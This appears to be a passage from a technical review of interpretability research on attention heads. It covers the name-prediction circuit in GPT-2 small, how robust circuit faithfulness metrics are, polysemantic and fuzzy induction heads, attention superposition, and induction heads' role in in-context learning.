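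The circuit needs both sources of the signal. Its logit difference falls from 3.10 to 0.97 without the induction heads, and to 0.60 without the duplicate-token heads. The two losses add up to more than 3.10, so neither group can fully replace the other. Removing the S-Inhibition heads, which both groups feed, lowers the logit difference to 0.24.

### Name Movers that score as induction heads

*Some common confusion about induction heads* notes that four heads are in the top 10% for both prefix matching and copying: L5H5, L6H9, L9H6 and L9H9. In this circuit, the first two are induction heads and the last two are Name Movers, so the scores cannot separate two classes of head that do quite different things.

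| | L5H5 and L6H9 | L9H6 and L9H9 |
|---|---|---|
| On repeated random tokens | attend to the induction token and copy it | attend to the induction token and copy it |
| Position in the Alice sentence | second " Bob" | final " to" |
| Token they attend to | " went" | " Alice" |
| Route to the answer | through S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers | directly to the logits |

When L9H6 attends to " Alice", it is not following the induction rule, because " Alice" comes after "Then," rather than after an earlier " to". L9H6 and L9H9 may copy whichever token earlier heads direct them to. On random tokens, that would be the token induction predicts, and here it is the name that is not repeated. This would fit both results, but testing it would require path patching on random tokens.

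Wang and colleagues describe L5H8 and L5H9 as "fuzzy" induction heads, and L5H8 gives " went" less than 10% of its attention. Neither is among the six induction heads identified from TransformerLens scores. Of those six, only L5H5 and L6H9 are in the circuit, and neither is an S-Inhibition head. The other four have no known part in the task. A researcher who started from the scores could use L5H5 and L6H9 as leads, but would still have to trace connections to find the rest of the circuit.

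### Backup Name Movers

When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers, GPT-2 small's logit difference fell by only 5%. A much larger drop would be expected, because these heads write the answer.

They then repeated path patching on the damaged model to see which heads now affected the logits directly. They labelled eight of these heads Backup Name Movers, choosing those with an effect above 2% that did not already belong to another class. Four of them (L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10) behave much like Name Movers, while L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both. L11H2 favors the first " Bob", and L9H7 attends to the second " Bob" and lowers its logit.

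Removing the Name Movers L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 cannot change what the backup heads L9H0 and L9H7 write, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and L10H0 is in the next layer. So these two heads do not start working when the Name Movers stop, as the name "backup" suggests. Any change in their measured effect has to come from the MLPs and normalization that process their output afterwards.

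The Negative Name Movers also account for some of the recovery. After the removal they lowered the right name's logit less than before, and L10H7 even began to raise it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of change explains most of what looks like backup behaviour. Instead of removing L9H6 and L9H9, they weakened their signal by degrees. They paired each sentence with a copy in which the two names had changed places, and set the two heads' output according to a dose $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the heads work normally, at $\lambda = 0$ their output is halfway between the two sentences, and at $\lambda = -1$ it is the output from the other sentence. They then measured how much each later head $r$ contributed to the right answer, and fitted a straight line:

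$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the head opposes the Name Movers when they work normally and opposes them less as they weaken. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in layers 10 and 11, where they can respond to L9H6 and L9H9. Nine are in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and the tenth is L11H6. Seven of the ten fit the line, all with negative slopes. L10H7 has by far the steepest slope, at $-0.886$. The other six slopes sum to $-0.360$, and the steepest of them is L11H2's, at $-0.127$.

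On this account, much of the "backup" is L10H7 suppressing the answer less when there is less to suppress. Earlier research found that L10H7 lowers the logit of tokens the model is about to repeat. The evidence covers only ten heads on one task. The test doses lay between the fitted ones, so they show that the response is smooth but not that it is exactly linear. L11H10 fitted poorly until Ahmad and colleagues controlled L10H7 as well. The result still matters for anyone ablating a head, because a 5% drop could come from other heads replacing it or from other heads no longer opposing it, and only measuring those heads can distinguish the two.

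### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three tests for a circuit. Let $M$ be the whole model, and let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ works normally and every other head's output is fixed at its average over similar sentences with three different names.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform like the model. The gap is

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 3.56 - 3.10 = 0.46,$$

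so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's logit difference.

**Completeness** is harder to satisfy. If the model had two separate circuits that could each do the task, either one alone would be faithful, but an explanation that included only one would be missing half of what the model does. Wang and colleagues therefore remove the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the model, and require

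$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

to stay small for every choice of $K$. With 26 heads there are about 67 million choices, so they sampled. The gap was small when they removed random sets or whole classes. When they searched for the worst sets, one step at a time, it reached 3.09, nearly as large as the circuit's entire logit difference. The four sets they list as examples each include at least one induction head and one previous-token head. This may mean that the model has other ways of detecting a repeated name that the circuit leaves out, though four sets from one search are not much evidence.

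**Minimality** requires every head in the circuit to make a difference, at least after some other heads have gone. For each head $v$, there must be a set $K$ for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. All 26 heads passed, but the bar was low, at about 1% of the model's logit difference. Removing L9H0, for instance, changed the result only from 0.45 to 0.41. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a head can also pass by making things worse. With the other two Name Movers already gone, removing L9H6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

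The comparison with a simpler circuit is the best argument for using more than one test. Wang and colleagues built the simpler circuit from 13 heads, leaving out all the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, so it scored better on faithfulness than the full circuit. Its weakness showed only in the completeness test, where the model often did much better than the 13-head circuit after the same heads were removed from both.

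Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict that if GPT-2 small ranks a name lower because it is repeated, repeating the right name as well should cause mistakes. They added a sentence such as "Alice had a good day" in the middle of the prompt. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence was about Bob, the wrong name, the error rate was only 0.4%. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, but it does not show that these particular heads detect it.

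### How the test changes the result

The 87% figure depends heavily on how Wang and colleagues measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with small changes to the method.

| Change | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual connections instead of whole heads | much higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
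| Use a head's output on another prompt instead of its average | lower |
| Ablate at every position, not only those outside the circuit | lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | higher |
| Put the repeated name first ("Bob and Alice") | higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | higher |

The last change can greatly affect the score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 6 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 4 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives $2.5/3.25$, or 77%, while the separate percentages are 67% and 200%, which average 133%. Prompts on which the model has almost no preference can produce enormous percentages, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands. Even among the middle half of prompts, scores were spread over as much as 50 percentage points, so the circuit often doesn't match the model on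 a particular sentence, although it does on average.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Averaging over sentences with three names preserves the information that a name should come next, so it tests only how the model predicts which name comes next. Zero ablation removes that information too, so a circuit that passes the test must also include whatever makes the model predict a name at all.

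The choice of test sentences also affects a circuit's faithfulness score. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automated method to find separate GPT-2 circuits for the two name orders. The circuit found on "Alice and Bob" sentences had a faithfulness of $-0.12$ on those sentences and 0.20 on "Bob and Alice" sentences. The circuit found on "Bob and Alice" sentences scored $-0.25$ on "Alice and Bob" sentences and 0.12 on its own. Both circuits did better when the repeated name came first, as Wang and colleagues' circuit did in Miller and colleagues' tests. A difference between two circuits' scores may therefore only reflect the sentences each was tested on.

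*MIB* tries to make such scores comparable by fixing the prompts and the replacement inputs. It also divides faithfulness into two measures. Writing $f(k)$ for the share of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers when it contains a proportion $k$ of the connections, they are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

CPR rewards circuits that perform the task well, while CMD penalizes any departure from the model's behavior, even when the circuit performs better. Both are useful for studying heads like the Negative Name Movers. These heads lower the right answer's logit, so leaving them out should improve CPR, but an account of what GPT-2 small does has to include them.

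*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four discovery methods repeatedly on models from the InterpBench benchmark. It found that faithfulness, a standard test, sometimes favored a worse circuit even when the same method had already found a better one of the same size. How often this happened depended on the ablation. Repeated runs may help somewhat. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two of the most effective strategies in that competition, which was based on *MIB*, were combining several methods and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

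### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Automated methods let us see how much the analyst's choices affect the circuit. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on this task in GPT-2 small, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The model has 32,491 connections when each head's queries, keys and values are counted separately. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections.

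Size explains part of this. A circuit of 10 connections and one of 1,000 can share at most 1% by this measure, even if the larger contains the smaller. Size also affects which layers seem to matter. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour happens. Of the circuits classed as sparse, 74% pointed mainly to late layers, while 84% of the distributed ones pointed mainly to early layers. Mahale treats these statements as contradictory. They could also describe different parts of one process, since Wang and colleagues' circuit begins with duplicate-token heads in layer 0 and ends with name-writing heads in layers 9 to 11.

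Circuit size explains only part of the disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only the layers they pointed to, 27% of pairs still disagreed. Among random circuits, 38% of pairs disagreed, so the methods do find something real, but two competent analysts could easily report different answers. The choice of metric contributed most to the disagreement between statements.

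Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, offer a more reassuring explanation for such differences. Redundant connections may create many equivalent circuits, and a method may find any one of them. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, varying only how common the input tokens were. The circuits had different connections but worked about equally well on one another's inputs. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Redundancy does not seem to explain Mahale's results, because Mahale also compared what the circuits did and found almost no agreement beyond chance. The two studies used different tasks and models, and Mahale varied far more settings.

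Makou and colleagues also found that keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. But in Miller and colleagues' tests of the 26-head circuit, selecting individual connections raised the score. Because the effect can go either way, there is no standard correction for comparing a study that tests heads with one that tests connections.

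### Finding the connections from a single run

Path patching needs a carefully matched second prompt for every comparison. *Every Component Is a Lookup* introduces a method that traces a prediction back through one ordinary run, without changing anything inside the model. It holds the attention weights and MLP activations at the values they took in that run, and then divides credit for the answer in four steps:

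1. Give each component credit for its direct contribution to the logit difference.
2. Divide a head's credit among the positions it attended to, according to how much it moved from each.
3. Split each position's share equally between the head's query, key and value, then divide each part among the earlier components that supplied it.
4. Repeat until all the credit reaches the token embeddings.

The trace can also start from a particular head and rank the earlier heads that feed it. Wang and colleagues had named three connections and specified whether each used queries, keys or values. The study looked for all three on 100 prompts. In the table, "found" is how often the expected class appeared anywhere in the ranking, and "rank" is the position of its highest-placed head.

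| Connection | Found (layer 0 left out) | Median rank (layer 0 left out) | Median rank with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Inhibition heads to Name Movers' queries | 100% | 1 | 3 |
| Duplicate-token heads to S-Inhibition heads' values | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| Induction heads to S-Inhibition heads' values | 96% | 2 | 5 |
| Previous-token heads to induction heads' keys | 98% | 3 | 7 |

The method also distinguishes connections to queries from connections to keys. S-Inhibition heads rank first among the inputs to the Name Movers' queries but only tenth among the inputs to their keys, which agrees with path patching. Because the two methods work so differently, their agreement is good independent support for the main connections in the circuit.

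Including layer 0 makes most of the ranks in the last column worse, because its heads get high credit whether or not a name repeats. The study compared the original prompts with matched ones containing three different names. The table gives the average share of the credit for some heads.

| Head | Class | Feeding | Repeated name | No repeated name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | S-Inhibition heads | 4.39% | 0.21% |
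| L5H5 | Induction | S-Inhibition heads | 3.01% | 0.25% |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | induction heads | 2.92% | 0.46% |
| L0H11 | not in the circuit | S-Inhibition heads | 13.86% | 14.40% |
| L0H1 | Duplicate-token | S-Inhibition heads | 10.82% | 14.65% |

L0H11 has no known part in the task, yet it has more than four times as much credit as L5H5. The study suggests that layer-0 heads act like a constant term, adding something to every computation regardless of the prompt. A component can have high credit even if the model would choose the same name without it, because credit measures how much the component contributed to the run that took place.

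Comparing matched prompts helps, but it can miss heads that matter. L0H1 receives more credit when no name repeats than when one does, so by this comparison it looks as irrelevant as L0H11. But when Wang and colleagues removed it after the other two duplicate-token heads, the circuit's logit difference fell from 1.90 to 0.60. L0H1 writes to the residual stream at every position, and a repeated name probably changes the content of what it writes more than the amount. The credit score is a quick way to shortlist connections, but finding out which of them the answer depends on takes an ablation or path patching.

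## Checking what the same heads do on ordinary text

Researchers used random tokens to identify L5H5 as an induction head, and sentences built from 15 templates to trace its part in how the model chooses a name. GPT-2 small saw little text of either kind in training. On ordinary text, some heads with high induction scores also have other functions, and some heads with low scores depend heavily on earlier text.

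### What random tokens leave out

On repeated random tokens, a head has nothing to respond to except repetition. A head that matches words with their translations when the text contains a translation, and matches exact repeats otherwise, could therefore score as highly as a head that only ever matches exact repeats. Variengien suspects this kind of fallback, but the induction score doesn't measure how common it is.

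A low induction score can also mislead, since some low-scoring heads in GPT-2 small depended on distant context. This evidence is informal because Variengien's reply below *Some common confusion about induction heads* doesn't name the heads or give figures.

### Induction heads that translate and classify

Olsson and colleagues looked for heads with other abilities in a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They describe three such heads, all of which count as induction heads on random tokens.

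| Head | Prefix matching | Copying | On other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 | repeats names and phrases |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 | finds the next word in another language |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 | finds earlier examples of the same category |

When a text gives the same sentences in English, French and German, the translation head attends to the earlier word whose meaning should come next. The languages order their words differently, so its attention departs from the straight diagonal that the induction score measures. It scores higher on prefix matching than the literal copying head, but its copying score of 0.20 is so low that a strict threshold would exclude it. Even when it attends to the right foreign word, it does not always raise the logit of the translation. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further.

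They tested the pattern-matching head on lines such as "January bird", each followed by a colon and a number for one of four categories. At the colon after "January bird", the head attends mainly to the earlier line "April fish", which also pairs a month with an animal. It attends little to "grey bird", although that line also contains "bird". On similar problems, about 65% of its attention goes to the right places, compared with about 25% if attention were spread evenly over the earlier lines.

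Olsson and colleagues offer two explanations for why these heads also copy random tokens. Literal copying may be a special case of a more general operation, just as translating English into English is a special case of translation. Or a head may copy literally when it reads token embeddings directly, and match meanings when it reads the output of earlier layers. If the second explanation is right, cutting off the head's input from earlier layers should stop it translating but leave some of its literal copying intact. Olsson and colleagues chose the three heads as examples, so we can't tell from these results how many induction heads have such abilities.

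### Inspecting all 144 heads of GPT-2 small

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader survey. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors by adding up a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers then work out what each feature represents by reading the passages where it is most active.

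Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each layer of GPT-2 small, on the vector that joins the outputs of the layer's 12 heads. A feature's direction $d_i$ therefore splits into 12 pieces, one per head. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}.$$

For each head, they took the ten features with the largest shares and judged whether these had anything in common.

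| The head's ten features | Heads |
|---|---|
| All related | 14 |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 |
| In two clear groups | 4 |
| More varied | 118 |

They conclude that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic, meaning each does several unrelated jobs. The estimate counts every head outside the first row (130 of 144).

Kissane and colleagues treat 90% as a lower bound because a head whose top ten features are related may have another job that an eleventh would reveal. But the figure could also be too high, since it depends on what counts as a single job. All ten of L5H10's features promote words that suit the topic of the text. The annotator classed the head as polysemantic because the topics were unrelated, but one could also say its only job is tracking the topic.

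The autoencoder features for one head, L10H2, suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. To check this without the autoencoders, they wrote prompts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing L10H2 did the most damage on both tasks. It is also one of the Backup Name Movers in the Alice and Bob circuit, so a researcher could give it three different labels depending on the prompts. For most of the other heads, the evidence that they do several jobs comes only from the features.

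### Long and short matches

The features gave Kissane and colleagues reason to think that L5H1 and L5H5 do different kinds of induction. L5H1's features were active mainly where at least two tokens in a row had appeared before. In "New York Times … New York", for example, both " New" and " York" match, and induction predicts " Times". L5H5's features usually needed only the current token to match.

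Kissane and colleagues then tested this on random tokens, varying how many tokens matched. L5H1's induction score was below 0.3 with one matching token and above 0.7 with two or more. L5H5 scored about 0.7 with just one. They also took real passages in which several tokens matched and replaced one token so that only the current token still matched, as if " New York" had become " table York". L5H1's average attention to the induction token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still 0.43 after the change.

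The standard induction score hides this difference. In a repeated block, only the first token of the second copy lacks a matching token before it. With 50-token blocks, 48 of the 49 positions in the score have at least two matching tokens, so a head that needs two could still score

$$\frac{48}{49} \approx 0.98.$$

Repeated blocks therefore make L5H1 and L5H5 look more interchangeable than they are on ordinary text, where a single word often recurs in a new phrase. An ablation on repeated blocks has the same bias. L5H1 might make up for the loss of L5H5 there but do much less when only one token matches. The finding that GPT-2 small copies well without its top induction head may not extend to such cases.

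L5H1 also needs information about the token two places back, which a single previous-token head doesn't supply. L2H2 and L4H11 could supply it together if L4H11 passes on what L2H2 has written, but Kissane and colleagues did not trace this connection.

L6H9 seems to be more specialized. All ten of its features concern induction, so it is one of the 14 heads that may have only one job. L7H10, another induction head, is in the same group. The features also support the earlier identification of L4H11 as a previous-token head. Ten features are too few to rule out other jobs, especially rare ones.

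### The position signal in the Alice and Bob circuit

Features learned from ordinary text also helped with a question Wang and colleagues had left open. At the second " Bob", the induction heads write information about the position of the first, possibly the distance between the two.

Kissane and colleagues removed the features of attention layer 5 one at a time at the second " Bob". Removing any one of three features lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2, and all three depended on the word " and". Two features mark the repeated name as one that came before " and", as in "Bob and Alice went", and another marks it as one that came after, as in "Alice and Bob went".

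To test this without the autoencoders, they replaced the output of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second " Bob" with output from altered prompts. One set of prompts had different names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two copies of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of " and". The model retained 93% of its logit difference, measured against zeroing the output. Changing only " and" to " alongside" left 44%, and five other replacements, including a comma, left between 29% and 68%. The signal therefore mostly encodes which side of " and" the name was on. The extra text also changed the distance between the two copies, so the signal cannot be a simple distance.

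Ordinary copying can explain only one of the two cases. If " Bob" came before " and", copying " and" records that the two were neighbors. If " Bob" came after " and", copying " went" alone would not record the " and". Other information must be involved, perhaps written at " went" by earlier heads. The experiment replaced the output of whole layers, so it cannot show how much of the signal came from L5H5, L6H9 or the other heads in their layers.

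### Several possible continuations

Ordinary text can also contain several possible continuations for an induction head to copy, unlike the usual two-copy test. If " Michael Jordan" and " Michael Brown" have both appeared, induction at the next " Michael" could predict either surname. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) studied how induction heads select between such continuations, using layer 15 of the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B.

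When a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* was repeated seven times, head 1 attended mostly to the latest repetition, head 6 mostly to the first, and head 4 about equally to all of them. Head 7 also attended to all the repetitions, but included the tokens around the match. With only two copies of the phrase, there is a single earlier match, so heads 1, 4 and 6 could get the same score.

Saanum and Schulz then scrambled the words of the third repetition. Heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it, even though it contained all the same tokens. In another test, they scrambled the phrase in three different ways and mixed copies of the three versions. Head 7 at first attended to all three versions equally, then increasingly to earlier copies of the version being processed. Saanum and Schulz suggest that the head learns from prediction errors as it processes the text.

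A preference for longer matches could explain at least part of this. Scrambling changes which token comes before each word, so a head like L5H1 would also ignore the scrambled copy. Near the start of the mixed sequence, there may be no earlier copy of the current version to attend to. Saanum and Schulz measured only attention, so it is unclear how much these preferences affect the model's predictions.

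### Matching sounds and meanings

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their HeadVis tool displays where a head attends across a large sample of text and includes an induction score measured on ordinary text.

Luger and colleagues found induction heads throughout the model. The early ones often copied literally, while those in the middle layers tended to match more loosely, which researchers call fuzzy induction. The new score misses these looser matches because, like the random-token score, it counts only exact repeats.

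One of the fuzzy heads matches rhymes. At the end of "gleam" in a poem, it attends to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not appeared before, so exact induction would have had nothing to match. To explain the attention, Luger and colleagues broke it down into features. Write the vector at the current position as a sum of features $u_a$ with strengths $f_a$, and the vector at the earlier position as a sum of features $u_b$ with strengths $g_b$. Apart from a constant factor and any error in these sums, the attention score is then

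$$s \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\, \big(u_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, u_b\big),$$

so each pair of features adds or subtracts a definite amount. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, also explain attention patterns through pairs of features.

The strongest feature pair for "gleam" combined a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head's OV circuit read a line-break feature and wrote a feature that predicts a line break, as a literal induction head would. The fuzziness is therefore all in the QK circuit, which decides where the head attends.

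Other heads match words across languages, words with opposite meanings, or "aunt" with "uncle". *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* uses a separate name, concept induction heads, for heads that copy whole words and their meanings. A head that matched only sounds or meanings could score low on both random and ordinary text, even though it would still be doing a form of induction.

### Separating repetition from ordinary prediction

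An attention score on ordinary text still doesn't show that repetition caused the attention. Kissane and colleagues handled this problem well when they studied a feature in a two-layer model. The feature seemed to represent that "board" should come next because of induction, but it might have represented only that "board" was likely.

Researchers gave the model a sentence about a student running fingernails on "a chalk". The model confidently predicted "board", but the feature stayed inactive. It became active when they added "chalkboard" earlier in the text. They also removed the feature wherever it was active in 10 million tokens of text, and 82% of the resulting increase in loss came from places where "board" was the correct prediction.

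The same model had many features like this. Kissane and colleagues found 586 that came mainly from one induction head and checked whether each was active when its token was due to repeat but inactive before the token first appeared. 450 of them passed, compared with 3 of 500 features that came mainly from elsewhere. The check was automatic and fairly crude, but it used ordinary text and, unlike a list of a head's strongest examples, had a control group.

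### One head with three jobs

Earlier research had identified an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps the model keep track of line width. It attends from one line break to the previous one. When Luger and colleagues looked at the head on a wider range of text, they found two more jobs:

- **Years:** The model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- **Long words:** The model splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the head attends from "ability" to "interpret".

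These and line breaks account for most of the examples they saw. They also compared the head's queries, keys and outputs across the three jobs, using the few directions in which each set of vectors varied most. The jobs formed separate clusters in all three sets, which suggests that the head treats them differently. This is not conclusive, because directions with high variance may have little effect on attention.

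Even after identifying a head's job, Luger and colleagues could not fully predict the head's behavior. The examples and features suggested that the head responds to every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tried each year in the same sentence, it attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

An attention head can write in many directions, up to 64 independent ones in GPT-2 small, and can use different directions for different jobs. Later components may therefore be able to separate a head's jobs from its output alone. A single neuron always writes in one direction, so later components could distinguish its different meanings only by also using the outputs of other neurons.

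Another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 shows how hard it can be to count a head's jobs. Researchers knew that it helped choose answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples on general text were multiple-choice questions. It also attended to relevant content in dialogues and in texts that classify sentiment. Its vectors formed one continuous cloud rather than clusters, and its key weights brought together features for different kinds of relevant content that were almost unrelated in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general job, finding content that the model is about to repeat. They examined only a few examples and could not state the job precisely enough to test it. If they are right, a method that counts unrelated features could count one general job as several, which is another reason not to take the 90% figure for GPT-2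 small too literally.

### Attention that the tokens do not explain

Luger and colleagues also studied a head that seemed to attend between places and people at random. In one text, it attended strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

The head's behaviour on simpler sentences suggested a rule. In 185 constructed sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country when one of them was foreign, the head attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time when it reached the country's name. The head's weights are consistent with this result. Countries and their own cities have somewhat similar vectors in the residual stream, with an average cosine of 0.17. The head's query and key weights reverse this similarity, giving an average cosine of −0.47 between a country's query and its own cities' keys, compared with 0.01 for cities in other countries.

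This is connected to the word "a" through Zambia. The text was about a trip to Zambia and mentioned a Zambian charity called Chikumbuso. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the charity's name and written features for Zambia at "a". The later head read those features, and Ivory Coast was the country that didn't belong.

Luger and colleagues checked this by changing the country. Attention to "a" was 0.87 with Ivory Coast and 0.08 with Zambia. The median for the other African countries was 0.27, so a mismatch mattered but does not explain why Ivory Coast had such a strong effect. Many of the head's other examples did not clearly follow the rule, and Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what the head does.

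In the standard account of induction, the later head uses K-composition, which means its keys depend on what an earlier head wrote. Researchers know in advance what the earlier head should have written on random tokens, but on ordinary text it could be almost anything. A head whose attention looks meaningless there may just be reading information that the tokens don't show.

### One job spread over several heads

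Polysemantic heads each do several jobs. The converse problem, which researchers call attention superposition, is a single job spread over several heads so that none of them can be understood alone. It differs from redundancy, where each head does the same recognizable job and could do it without the others.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) proposed the idea using small one-layer models. The models had to predict different tokens after different current tokens, even though the relevant earlier token was the same each time. A single head cannot do this properly. If it attends to position $j$, it adds

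$$A_{ij}\, W_U W_{OV}\, x_j$$

to the logits. The current token can change the size of this vector, through $A_{ij}$, but not its direction.

Several heads together can have an effect that none of them has alone. As an invented example, suppose two heads can attend to the same earlier token. When head 1 attends to it, that head adds 1 to the logit of X and 0.7 to that of Z. When head 2 attends to it, that head adds 1 to the logit of Y and 0.7 to that of Z. If both attend to it, the logit of Z rises by 1.4, more than the logit of X or Y, which each rise by 1.

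| Current token | Heads that attend | Logit of X | Logit of Y | Logit of Z | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | X |
| Q | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | Y |
| R | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | Z |

The two heads predict Z only in combination. Someone who studied only head 1 would probably conclude that its function is to predict X. They would then find it hard to explain why removing it also stops the model from predicting Z after R.

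The early evidence for superposition came from toy models and was not very secure. *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* notes that Anthropic revised its account of how the first model worked after studying a simpler version with two heads. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), another toy model had to fit five attention jobs into two heads. Superposition, in which the model mixed the jobs together, appeared mostly when each job moved only a small amount of information.

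In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for superposition in a real 18-layer language model. They trained a 100,000-feature replacement for an attention layer, in which each feature could combine the attention patterns of several heads. They then trained a version that limited each feature to one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated.

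Jermyn and colleagues call this significant evidence of attention superposition, but redundancy might produce some of the same result. If six induction heads all help to copy a token, one unrestricted feature can represent them together, while the restricted version may need a separate feature for each head. Consistent with this, they found that their induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, often in nearly identical proportions. Redundancy less easily explains why the restricted features connected unrelated tokens.

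They also found signs that jobs extend across layers. They trained one autoencoder on the two layers with the clearest induction heads, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same accuracy. A study of one layer at a time could therefore miss part of a job even if it includes every head in that layer.

In 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed an example of attention superposition in a real language model. They want to find a behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head but becomes clear when several are viewed together. The heads that control line breaks in Claude Haiku 3.5 do not qualify, because each head's role can be understood on its own.

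Kissane and colleagues' survey of GPT-2 small could not settle the matter, because they deliberately chose features that depended mostly on one head. But in their two-layer model, they found a feature for being inside a question starting with "Which". Three heads each accounted for more than a tenth of its variation, and together they mostly moved information from the word "Which". This could be superposition, or three heads doing similar jobs whose effects add up.

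## Judging claims about in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads may produce most of the in-context learning in large language models. In-context learning means using earlier parts of a prompt to predict later parts better, without changing the model's weights. For example, a model might see three English words with their French translations in a prompt, then translate a fourth. If they were right, a score based on repeated random tokens would identify the heads responsible for one of language models' most useful abilities.

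Later experiments support the narrower claim that induction heads provide much of the benefit models get from repeated text but seem to matter less when the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

### Two measures of in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts early and late tokens in ordinary text. If $L_t$ is the average loss at token $t$, their measure (with the sign reversed, so that higher is better) is

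$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

The other common measure is few-shot accuracy. Researchers give the model several examples of a task and then a new question, and count how often it answers correctly.

A head can matter a lot for one measure and very little for the other. For example, copying can't complete the prompt "Greece : Athens, China : Beijing, Egypt :" with " Cairo", because that word isn't in the prompt. An induction head at the last colon would attend to " Athens" and " Beijing", which followed the earlier colons, and make those wrong answers more likely.

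The same head could still be very useful on ordinary text. Suppose it lowers the loss by 1 nat whenever induction gives the right token, which happens for 10% of tokens at position 50 and 40% at position 500. Removing it would raise $L_{50}$ by 0.1 and $L_{500}$ by 0.4, so the token-loss difference would fall by 0.3 nats.

A head that causes later layers to output the name of a capital city would have the opposite profile. The model's answer to the Egypt question might depend on that head, but its predictions would depend on it in few passages of web text. If a head lowers the loss equally at positions 50 and 500, removing it leaves the token-loss difference unchanged.

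The token-loss difference was about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, although larger models are generally much better at few-shot tasks. The larger models gained most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, before this measure begins. In small attention-only models, removing most heads other than induction heads raised the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues suggest that these ablations damaged ordinary prediction and so left more for the context to contribute, in which case a higher value can mean that the model has become worse.

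### The phase change in training

Olsson and colleagues analyzed 34 models, from one-layer transformers to a 13-billion-parameter model. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and stayed there. This phase change happened after about 1 to 3 billion tokens in the small models and 2.5 to 5 billion in the large ones. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared at the same time, and the loss curve showed a bump. In ordinary one-layer models, which never formed induction heads, the token-loss difference stayed low.

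The timing alone doesn't show that the heads caused the improvement. Around this point, a model might learn to combine the outputs of different layers, which would make induction and many other mechanisms possible. The timing is also imprecise for the large models, because Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots of each, and the amount of training roughly doubled from one snapshot to the next.

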